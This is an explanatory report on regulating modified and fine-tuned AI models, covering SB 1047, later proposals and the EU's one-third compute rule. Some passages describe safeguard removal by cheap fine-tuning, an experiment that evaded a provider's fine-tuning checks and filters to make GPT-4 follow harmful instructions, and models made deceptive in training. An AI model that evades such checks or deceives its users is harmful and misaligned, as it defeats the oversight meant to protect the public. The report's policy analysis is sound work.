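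If a terrorist then used B's version to make a weapon, the bill would have let the state's attorney general sue A but not B, although B would still have been answerable under ordinary negligence law. The maximum civil penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of A's training compute, or $21 million to $33 million here, and the attorney general could also seek damages. A could not have used its licence to shift this liability to B, because the bill voided such terms. Under the EU's Article 25, by contrast, a company's own terms can reduce its duties.

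When legislators added the $10 million condition, they also put it into the definition of a derivative. Under the literal wording, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. B's cheap version fell outside that clause, although it might have counted as a copy combined with other software. This was almost certainly a mistake, and it confused careful readers. A legal commentary by Inside Global Tech, for example, described the clause as covering fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

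Another gap arose when several companies modified a model in turn. Calvin explained that each fine-tuner would count only its own compute, since it might not know how much earlier ones had used. If two unconnected companies each added 2 × 10^25 FLOP, neither would become a developer, although their combined compute exceeded the threshold. Tools and scaffolding had no threshold, so A's duties extended to any agent that someone else built around its model, however elaborate. A would probably have had no duties concerning a model distilled from its outputs, because that model is not a copy of A's. The distilled model's developer would probably have had none either, unless its own training run was large enough.

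### Whether a developer can answer for strangers

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the online-course company Coursera, argued in TIME that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, he wrote, and its manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open-source AI, gave the example of a word processor used to write a ransom note. They wanted the law to divide responsibility according to each company's ability to cause or prevent harm. Representative Zoe Lofgren, quoted in Reason, predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for misuse by others.

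The final bill dealt with some of these objections. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and a ransom note would rarely lead to mass casualties. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face wrote a week before the August amendments, when the bill still required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models and derivatives were safe. The amendments required "reasonable care" instead, which is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Brookings notes that developers already owe this under negligence law, and that the new wording was probably less strict. A developer that tested properly and took sensible precautions would not have broken the law simply because someone misused its model.

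Supporters also replied to Ng's main point. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, by Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, argues that the cost of harm should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent it, and asks what the "application" is when a criminal uses a model to do massive damage. A regulator can inspect a maker of blenders or triage software, but a terrorist doesn't submit a product for inspection. The motor comparison also assumes that the general-purpose part supplies nothing that is hard to get elsewhere. A bomb-maker can buy a motor anywhere, but if a model supplies expert knowledge that its user could not get otherwise, its developer is more like a laboratory that sells dangerous germs. Only the developer can decide what its model learns and whether to publish the weights.

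Howard wanted to regulate the deployment of systems, not the release of weights. He would have added up the compute of every model in a system, including earlier training, to decide whether the law covered it. By that count the law would have covered B's product, and whoever ran it, B or hospital C, would have had to make it safe. This works for triage errors, which B and C can see and A can't. It does little about a person who downloads the weights to plan an attack, because that person is then the deployer.

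Opponents had a stronger argument about uncertainty. Nobody could have told A in advance how much modification by strangers a reasonable developer should expect. A jury would have decided that after a disaster, knowing what had gone wrong. Brookings reports that committed people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might have found it careless to publish any model containing dangerous knowledge. A cautious company might have kept its weights private, as Lofgren feared. Russell and colleagues accepted that the bill might discourage some releases and thought this would be right where the risks were unreasonable.

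The dispute therefore depended on what a developer could do about derivatives before release, and in 2024 there was little evidence on this. Later experiments with worst-case testing and filtered training data suggest that the original developer could do a good deal about dangerous knowledge in derivatives, but much less about fine-tuning that removes refusals. Mowshowitz had a different reason for holding the original developer responsible for models with small modifications. He argued that if any fine-tuning ended that responsibility, open-weight developers would answer for almost nothing, since anyone could easily remove the safeguards.

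### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day (FastDemocracy). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

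This was a fair criticism of the cost threshold. From 2027 the state could have revised the compute figures every year, but it could have adjusted the $100 million only for inflation. A program for designing poisons that cost $1 million to train would have stayed outside the bill, even if tests had shown it to be dangerous. A's model would also have fallen outside the bill, with its abilities unchanged, if the price of 10^26 FLOP had dropped below about $33 million before A started training. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, from opponents of the bill, makes the same point with two competitors, one of which could train a model above the cost threshold while the other trained a similar one six months later for less and had no duties.

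Newsom's objection that the bill overlooked small dangerous models is a reason to add rules for them, but it doesn't show that the largest models need none. The bill also covered more small products than his message suggests, because a specialised version of a covered model would normally have been a derivative. The April text had come closest to meeting his objection, by covering models that matched the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model with less compute. Legislators removed that clause and narrowed the bill to expensive training runs after critics complained that it threatened startups. Newsom then rejected the bill partly for being too narrow. Even the April text would have missed a model that was dangerous in one field but weak in general.

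Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill did ignore how systems were used, but a model that helps with a biological attack may be used almost entirely for harmless tasks. California could have regulated models and uses separately, as the EU does, and Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

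Newsom also objected that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Nobody had yet trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so nobody could have tested one. The thresholds were guesses, and according to the committee's own analysis, models just above 10^26 might prove harmless. Wiener's side could answer that the bill mostly required developers to test their models and write down their precautions, which would have produced some of the missing evidence. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and in 2025 he signed a lighter replacement, SB 53.

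## The 2025 debate over whom to regulate

Newsom's veto ended SB 1047 without settling who should answer for a modified model. In March 2025 Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compared three options: putting duties on modifiers, making original developers guard against modification, and relying on ordinary liability law and voluntary guidance. They wrote with the EU and Britain in mind, and assumed that lawmakers would regulate original developers regardless. Their analysis does not cover deployers who use a model unchanged. Four months later Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that lawmakers start by choosing which companies to regulate, rather than which models.

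### Duties for modifiers

Williams and colleagues list six kinds of duty that a law could place on a company like B. B might have to register with an authority, update A's technical documents to cover B's changes, test the modified model, restore safeguards that B's training had weakened, report incidents, and adopt internal policies, for example on copyright. A law could also forbid some modifications, such as fine-tuning on data about chemical or biological weapons.

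A company that modifies a model could have lighter duties than the original developer. The original developer may have written a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a given setting. The modifier might then only have to show that its version stays within the limits of that argument. But it can do this only if it has the original developer's documents, so a rule for modifiers may need to be paired with one requiring original developers to share them.

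Direct duties would let a regulator act against B without waiting for A to do so. Honest modifiers would know what the law requires of them, and even a duty only to register would let regulators know who the modifiers are. The main drawback is the number of companies involved. Small modifiers facing high compliance costs might leave the market, or ignore the law because they doubt that anyone will enforce it. Few people know how to write a good safety case, so requiring thousands of them would probably produce worse ones and leave officials less time to read each. Some modifiers couldn't comply at all. A company that fine-tunes through A's servers may disable a safeguard without noticing, and may lack the access to repair it.

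Williams and colleagues would therefore cover a modifier only if its changes raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or are likely to, and if a duty on the modifier would reduce that risk meaningfully. Officials can't easily observe either condition, so the paper reviews 15 measurable criteria that could stand in for them. These are the most important:

| Cover a modifier according to | In favour | Against |
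|---|---|---|
| Its staff or revenue | Easy to measure | Poor guide to risk |
| Compute or data used for the change | Easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards; a company can stop just below the line |
| Type of change, such as altered safeguards | Good guide to some risks | Ignores the size of the change; new techniques may escape |
| Type of data, such as weapons data | Targets risky training | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
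| Gain in ability | Probably a good guide to some risks | Known only after the change |
| Compute behind the original model | Good guide to what the model can do | Ignores what the modifier did |
| Whether the original developer can monitor changes | Rewards modifiers who choose monitored models | Penalises users of open weights |

No single row is enough. Combining the type of change with the compute used to train the original model comes closest to identifying the dangerous case that the fine-tuning experiments revealed, a capable model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

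### Duties for original developers

A law could instead require A to prepare for what modifiers might do. A would test before release whether fine-tuning could make its model dangerous, and leave a margin of safety for likely improvements. It would name forbidden modifications in its licence and tell modifiers about the model's limits. If A kept the weights on its own servers, it could also vet customers, monitor what they train on, cut off those who break the rules, and cap the amount of fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues give a cap of 10 percent of the original training compute as an example. For A's model that is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times what B used, so the cap would not restrict B.

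Several developers already do some of these things, and a regulator would have to supervise only a few wealthy companies. But if a modifier got around A's controls, the regulator might have no power over the modifier. A could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids A, unless the law held the parent company responsible. A company that answers for its customers' changes has a reason to ban changes altogether, or to store everyone's conversations to prove it was watching.

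The controls may also fail. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, evading both inspection of the training data and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. When A publishes its weights, it loses nearly all of these controls and has to rely on what it did before release.

### Liability and guidance

Lawmakers could also leave modified models to tort law, the ordinary law of liability for harm. It covers risks that no legislator foresaw and costs little to a company that harms nobody. It may work better for B than for A, because a company that builds medical software can easily foresee that a wrong ranking will injure a patient. The companies can also agree in advance who will pay, for example by having B promise to cover A's losses.

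Suing is hard for patients, who know little about how the model works yet have to prove that a particular company was careless and that this caused the injury. Courts also develop the law slowly. Legislators could have courts presume a company responsible until it proves otherwise, and the EU's new product liability rules are meant to make it easier to sue over software.

A government can issue voluntary guidance without a new law and use it to try out a requirement before making it compulsory. The guidance can also have some legal force, since a court may look at it when deciding what reasonable care means. B could cite the guidance when asking A for information. But many small modifiers would probably never read it, and someone who wants a model without safeguards would have no reason to follow it.

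### Generic drugs, aircraft parts and explosives

Williams and colleagues looked for precedents in industries where one company alters or resells another's product. The maker of a generic drug must show that its version matches the original. In the United States, this means having the same active ingredient, form and strength. In the EU and Britain, a company that changes an approved drug must notify the regulator of minor changes and get approval for major ones.

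The rule about changes carries over to AI better than the rule about generics. A generic is supposed to be the same as the original, while B fine-tunes A's model to get something different. A regulator could reasonably require B to match A's model only on safety, for example by refusing as many harmful requests. The comparison also assumes that a regulator has approved the original, but most governments have never approved an AI model. China's system comes closest, since a company that substantially retrains a filed model may need its own filing.

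Aviation regulators require a supplemental type certificate when someone modifies a certified aircraft, for example by adding wingtips that save fuel. The modifier has to show how the new part affects the whole aircraft, and a fundamental redesign may need a new certificate. The comparison fits the fine-tuning experiments well, because testing only B's medical skill would miss any lost refusals. It fails when officials have to separate small changes from large ones. An engineer can call an aircraft change minor if it barely affects weight, balance or structural strength, but there is no such list of properties for a model, and a small amount of training can have a large effect.

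EU law requires sellers of chemicals that could be used in bombs to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. A could do the same for customers who fine-tune on its servers, but not once anyone can download the weights from a third party and copy them without limit. Some duties from food law could be adapted to open models. American makers of food additives must put directions for safe use on the label, and A could attach similar directions to its weights, though these would help only honest modifiers. EU food businesses must record whom they bought from and whom they sold to. B could easily record that it started from A's model, which would help investigators after an accident, but A can't list everyone who downloaded its weights or recall the weights as a food company recalls contaminated flour.

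### The recommendation and its condition

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now for both original developers and those who modify their models. They also recommend that any regulation of original developers require them to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments and add safeguards where feasible. They would have governments regulate modifiers only later, if modified models cause enough harm despite the other measures.

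If that happens, the paper suggests covering a modifier only when the original model is itself regulated and the modifier meets one of two conditions. Either it has knowingly or intentionally altered the safeguards in a significant way, or it has some other reason to believe that its changes could have raised the risk to an unacceptable level. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute, perhaps starting at 10 percent of the threshold for regulating original models. A covered modifier would have to register and either show that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or take steps to contain the risk. The law could exempt modifiers of a model if its developer had shown that it could not cause serious harm even without safeguards.

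With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for original models, B would be more than thirty times below the compute figure. It would also escape the test about safeguards if it had weakened them by accident and never checked. A competitor that checked, found the damage and sold its product anyway would have to register. The test therefore gives modifiers a reason not to check. Regulators could answer that the published experiments give anyone who fine-tunes a model reason to suspect damage, but then the test would cover nearly every fine-tuner. A simpler remedy would be to require everyone who releases a modified version of a regulated model to run a short public test of refusals before and after the change.

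The condition about harm is also hard to apply. Verifiable cases are so scarce that regulators might wait for evidence that never becomes clear, and for a harm such as a biological attack, they shouldn't wait for the first case. They would at least need better information than they have. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests collecting it from the companies that host models, which can count downloads and users even when the developer can't. It cites a 2024 transparency index in which developers scored 15 percent on average for disclosing how people use their models.

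### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most of these schemes require a regulator to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law for the most advanced AI should avoid this question by covering any company whose annual spending on AI research passes a threshold, such as $1 billion. Instead of filing papers for each new model, a covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or offering. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to add substantial risk.

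A release in September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, showed how a model-based threshold can fail. OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 alongside a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many leading models at maths and programming, yet almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. How to count FLOP is also disputed. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed. If states answered differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in another.

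Much of the paper's argument concerns what happens inside a company without any release. A developer might use a powerful model privately to trade on financial markets. It might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. In another example, a developer has a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass a test alone, but the two are dangerous together. Rules about individual models or about what customers do would miss all of this. The paper compares AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal process can quickly make a safe product risky, and contrasts both with drug makers, whose pills don't change after they leave the factory.

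Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject the two most obvious alternatives. A law covering only companies whose models had shown dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. A law based on uses would cover far too many people. Their example is Texas's House Bill 1709, a 2025 proposal similar to Colorado's first law. They argue that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. That is an extreme reading of the bill, but their other objection to regulating uses is stronger. If training has made a model deceptive, the customer has little chance of detecting it.

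A company could try to split its research budget among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick in banking and labour law, and it would be hard to hide with only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

The objection about small companies is more serious. A's training run cost a few hundred million dollars, so A could train a model above every compute threshold now in use and still spend less than $1 billion a year. B would certainly be exempt. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which each increase in compute brings less improvement, so the advantage of the largest models shrinks and strong abilities become available to companies with little money. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread this way, but reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their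 own rules, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They say they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate dangerous systems behind the frontier. Their proposal is therefore a good way to supervise the richest developers, but it does almost nothing about modified open models.

### Ball's draft statute

Ball also wrote a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Under it, anyone who "fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies the weights" of an existing model is the developer of the resulting model, with no minimum amount of compute. A company that only adds tools around a model would usually be a deployer, and the draft leaves deployers mostly to state law.

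B would therefore count as a developer, but its duties would depend on its spending, users and products. The draft requires a public safety framework only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over 36 months, a much lower threshold than the Carnegie example of $1 billion in one year. The framework would have to cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. A developer with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States, and products that minors might foreseeably use, would have to publish a description of how its model should behave. A developer of a language model designed mainly for children would have to publish one regardless of its size. So a three-person company that fine-tuned A's weights into a reading tutor for children would have to publish a description, while B, with its medical software, would have neither duty.

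B's status matters more after an accident. Under the draft, courts would consider how a developer had distributed its model and who had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. If triage software runs on hospital C's computers, B or C is more likely than A to have that control. But the draft creates no presumption for or against anyone, so A could still be held liable if it had been careless. This is a sensible way to divide blame for a triage error. If a stranger uses B's version to write malware, however, most of the blame may fall on the stranger, who is the least likely to pay damages.

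### How a rule for one company changes the other

A rule for B may also change what A does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. In the simplest version of their model, A makes a product with safety β₀ and B raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Their profits are:

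A: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

B: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue for each unit of safety, δ is A's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of adding safety, which rises faster and faster. Suppose that r is 4, the companies split revenue equally, and both costs are 1. The formulas then give these results:

| Rule | Safety A adds | Safety B adds | Final safety | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
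| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B's product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| A's model must reach 2 and B's product 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the weak rule for B alone, A stops investing because the law forces B to do the work, and the product ends up less safe than with no rule. When both have strong duties, both earn more, because each can invest knowing that the other must too. The example fixes the split of revenue, but in the full model the companies bargain over it after they learn the rules. Laufer and colleagues found that the backfiring effect persists in that model across a wide range of settings.

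*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article in Fast Company Middle East by one of the three researchers, compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. It defines a weak rule as one that demands no more safety than the companies would have reached anyway, and says the model doesn't measure any existing law. The simple version of the model also assumes that B can only add safety. In the fine-tuning experiments the modifier often removed it, and a check on B's finished product is then worth more than the model implies. Even so, the result is a good reason not to regulate modifiers alone, and it supports the view of Williams and colleagues that any scheme must include duties on original developers.

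### Size, compute, capability or use

Other researchers disagreed about which trigger serves safety best. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments written before the Carnegie paper, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) preferred compute combined with tests of ability, because the special risks of advanced models come from the models rather than their developers. They would handle small firms separately, with explicit exemptions or lighter duties that lawmakers can revise. They argued that one set of paperwork can cover a family of similar models, including modified and distilled ones, but that a rule meant to prevent a particular danger may have to extend to every copy.

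Compute is harder to fake than many measures, but companies report it themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical way to verify the figures, or to check whether a developer has avoided a threshold by distilling or fine-tuning. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a rule that leaves out repeated computations and abandoned versions. *Frontier AI Auditing* would instead define frontier AI by performance, including any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition would cover a strong model from a small company and adjust as the technology improves, but someone would have to run the tests.

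The case for regulating uses came mostly from people worried about the cost or feasibility of anything else. a16z, an investment firm with a stake in the outcome, argues in *What Counts as an AI Startup* that companies will game any threshold and that developers can fine-tune powerful open models outside American jurisdiction. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, considers regulating applications within one country broadly feasible, but regulating frontier development much harder, partly because governments can't verify compliance abroad. These obstacles limit what any one country can do about weapons and malware, but rules for hospitals or employers don't make up for that lost control.

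| Exempt | Dangerous case that escapes | How a company could game it | Can those still covered act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies | A strong model from a small lab; B's version without refusals | Split the company, though courts can look through this | Yes, except over weights they have published |
| Low training compute | Small reasoning models; B, if only its own compute counts | Stop just below the line or leave out some compute | Yes, before release |
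| Low measured ability | Abilities that the tests miss | Test less, or test badly | Yes, if tests come before release |
| Uses not on a list | Malware, private use by the developer, deception learned in training | Forbid the listed use in the terms of service | Yes for errors in the field; rarely for faults in the base model |

An exemption for low measured ability lets through the least danger of the four, provided that the developer doesn't decide alone whether to test. Compute is useful for choosing which developers must test their models. A spending threshold suits duties about theft, sabotage and private use, because these risks matter much only at companies with something valuable to steal or use. None of these would protect a patient from bad triage, so hospital C and company B also need duties based on use. Whether B is small or large, it can run a few hundred test questions before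 it sells its software.

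## The EU's one-third rule for modified general-purpose models, 2025 and 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, so it had to act before that year's debate finished. Under the AI Act's preamble, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act doesn't specify when the fine-tuner becomes responsible for the result. Two weeks before the deadline, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a compute threshold. A modifier such as company B normally becomes a provider only if its changes take more than a third as much compute as the original training.

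### Duties under Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU needs a representative inside it.

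The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, as long as the model can produce language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that much. A model that can only transcribe speech or predict the weather is not general-purpose, however much compute its developer used.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when a model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce its risks across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, even if training has not begun.

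A provider can ask for release from Article 55 by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission won't accept existing safeguards as a reason, which makes sense because fine-tuning easily removes them. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to move as models improve, so the same abilities could bring Article 55 duties in one year and not in another. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* favors a fairly stable standard, because otherwise a model could leave the category when competitors overtook it, although its own risks hadn't changed.

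### The open-source exemption

A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, because published weights reveal little about that data.

The conditions are strict. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, alter and pass on the model, and the developer must publish its weights, architecture and usage information. Licences that limit use to research or require companies with many users to get further permission don't qualify. The developer can't charge for the model or make people buy support to get it, and collecting their personal data usually counts as payment. The developer may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, if the ban is proportionate and doesn't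 unfairly target particular groups.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Company A trained its model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times the threshold, so it has every duty in both articles even though it gives the weights away. The exemption mostly benefits developers of weaker models. If B builds on one of those, it loses little information, mainly details about the training and test data, because the developer must publish the model's capabilities and limitations to qualify.

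### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines' general standard, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original compute for the modification is an "indicative criterion", which suggests such a change but does not define it.

The European Commission states the rule more firmly on its question-and-answer page than in its guidelines, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. On that reading, B has no duties under Article 53 or 55. Under the guidelines' general standard, an official could argue that B's medical training, which may have weakened A's refusals, significantly changed the model's systemic risk, however little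 compute B used. Neither text is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must also meet the Article 55 duties. The guidelines don't explicitly limit those duties to the modifier's changes. Such a limit would be hard to apply, because a modifier can describe its own data separately but has to test the whole model to find out whether that data made it dangerous.

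These rules apply to modifiers who act independently of the original developer. If a customer fine-tunes a model on the servers of A, the original provider, A may count as the one who modified it. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. Changes the original provider makes after the main training run remain part of the same model, so A's duties would then cover the customer's version. B can't rely on A in this way because it downloaded the weights and controls its own copy.

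### The threshold for company B

The threshold is a third of A's 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 10^26 FLOP. B used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so it could have used more than three hundred times as much without reaching the threshold.

A fixed figure replaces the third if B can't be expected to know how much compute A used and can't estimate it either. For a model with systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. B's compute would still be one-eleventh of the systemic-risk figure. If A publishes its compute, the threshold for everyone who modifies its model is thirty times higher than that fixed figure. A company that spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP on retraining A's model would then normally have no provider duties for it. If A had kept its compute secret and nobody could estimate it, the same company would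 become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

The table compares the thresholds for different original models, assuming that B spends 3 × 10^23 FLOP on each.

| Compute behind the original model | Threshold if B knows it | Threshold if B can't know or estimate it | Does B become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 (A's model) | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
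| 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Only if it can't know or estimate the compute |
| 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |

The fixed figures are the lowest that the ordinary rule would give for a model just over the relevant threshold. A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute has to assume the smallest possible original, so it has a reason to press the developer for the number. A developer that wants others to build on its model has a reason to publish it. But the developer doesn't seem to have to tell the modifier, since the Commission lists compute in the file for authorities but not in the documentation for companies that build on the model.

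It is also unclear when a modifier "cannot estimate" the original model's training compute. The Commission explains how to calculate compute from the chips used or from the model's design, and allows a 30 percent error. Someone who has downloaded a model can count its weights, but often doesn't know how much text the developer trained it on. Epoch AI publishes estimates for many models, but the guidelines leave open whether a modifier has to look them up.

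### Larger changes to stronger models

B would have duties for its changes to the weakest model in the table, but not for changes to the strongest made with the same compute. B would also have Article 53 duties if it used its 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train a small general-purpose model from scratch, since that is above 10^23.

The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat models of different sizes equally. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data, so training a model with ten times as many weights on the same medical textbooks takes about ten times as much compute. Under a fixed limit, modifiers of large models would take on duties for changes that modifiers of small models could make freely.

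This argument supports only part of the rule. If N is the number of weights, D the amount of data in the original training and d the amount in the modification, then:

compute for the change ÷ original compute ≈ (N × d) ÷ (N × D) = d ÷ D

The number of weights cancels out, so the threshold is in effect a third of the amount of data the original developer trained on. If A used 30 trillion tokens, B's 0.1 percent would be about 30 billion, and B could use up to 10 trillion. If A had trained a model of the same size on 3 trillion tokens, B's limit would be 1 trillion. The Commission's reasoning explains why the limit should rise with the number of weights, but not why it should rise with the amount of text A used.

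A better defence of the rule is that new data changes a model's abilities less if the model has already learned from a lot of other data. This is plausible and fits the case of Cursor, whose large gains in programming came from extensive further training. But the defence doesn't work for safeguards, which training on a thousand harmless examples can weaken. A stronger model also has more dangerous knowledge behind its safeguards, so the same small change can do more harm.

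A company could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify A and stay below a third of A's training compute, although a developer that used as much to train a model from scratch would be at nine times the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission justifies duties above a third by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that A's provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which by Epoch AI's estimates would include training runs at least as large as any used for a complete model before 2025.

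The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might reach the threshold and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking". In practice, the rule spares nearly all modifiers from writing technical files and officials from reading them. Saving this work is a better reason to excuse B from documentation than from a short test of refusals.

### Modified models without a provider

If company B modifies company A's model but stays below the one-third threshold, there may be no company responsible for the modified model under the rules for models. A must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout its model's life, but the Commission doesn't automatically count other companies' changes as part of that life and instead handles them through the one-third rule. B's version is therefore not clearly a stage of A's model, and it isn't a new model with its own provider either.

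Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech and creates a much riskier "hate bot". If only original providers had duties, neither the organisation nor the original provider, which didn't do the fine-tuning, would have to evaluate the bot or reduce its risks. The Act's rules for deployers of high-risk systems wouldn't apply either, because a chatbot is not a high-risk system even if it produces mostly hate.

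Hacker and Holweg conclude that some fine-tuners must count as providers. The Commission agreed in principle, but it set its threshold so high that the hate bot would fall far below it. Only the general standard of significant change could bring the bot within the rules. The original provider must consider before release how people might misuse its model, but it cannot control a bot built from downloaded weights.

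A modifier can push a model over the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In the Commission's April 2025 draft, as Hacker and Holweg describe it, a modifier would also have become a provider if its compute and the original model's together crossed that threshold for the first time. The final guidelines contain no such clause. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 2.4 × 10^24, or 30 percent as much. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, but neither company used more than 10^25 itself, and the second stays below a third of the original's compute. The Commission does require providers to count the compute used to train any weights they started from, but this would apply to the second company only if it already counted as a provider.

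Distillation opens a similar route. The student's developer must count the compute it used to generate private training examples, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A company could therefore distil A's model into a general-purpose student with 10^24 FLOP and face only the ordinary Article 53 duties. Hacker and Holweg would assume that a student inherits the abilities of a teacher above the threshold unless evidence shows otherwise, which seems a sensible starting point.

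The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, regardless of its compute. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reports that an internal document listed further rules on the criteria for designation as a low priority.

### Adding a review of consequences

Hacker and Holweg compare three ways to decide when a modifier should become a provider. The first would treat all fine-tuning as substantial unless thorough testing showed that the model's risks had not materially changed. This fits the evidence about fine-tuning, but many small companies couldn't afford the tests. The second is the Commission's compute threshold. The third, their own "compute and consequence scanning" test, keeps the threshold and adds a review of what could go wrong. A modifier would normally become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review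 found a major risk.

The review borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product can fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not normally make the modifier a provider, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's documents could. Instructing a model to produce hate speech could also make the modifier a provider, even though it involves no training. If the review found a greater systemic risk, the modifier would take on the duties in Article 55. For other serious risks, it would have only the duties in Articles 53 and 54.

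This test would catch the hate bot, and it covers tools and instructions that a compute figure can't measure. It might still miss B, because a review of B's medical records would find nothing dangerous, yet the fine-tuning experiments showed that harmless data can weaken refusals. B would discover the damage only if its review included a test of the finished model. Hacker and Holweg recognise that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model unexpectedly, but they regard comprehensive evaluations as too heavy a burden to impose on every fine-tuner.

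The modifier would also carry out the review itself and so decide whether it was exempt, as companies did under New York's earlier AI rule. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of models and modifications, which would help if modifiers had to enter their review results and officials checked some of them.

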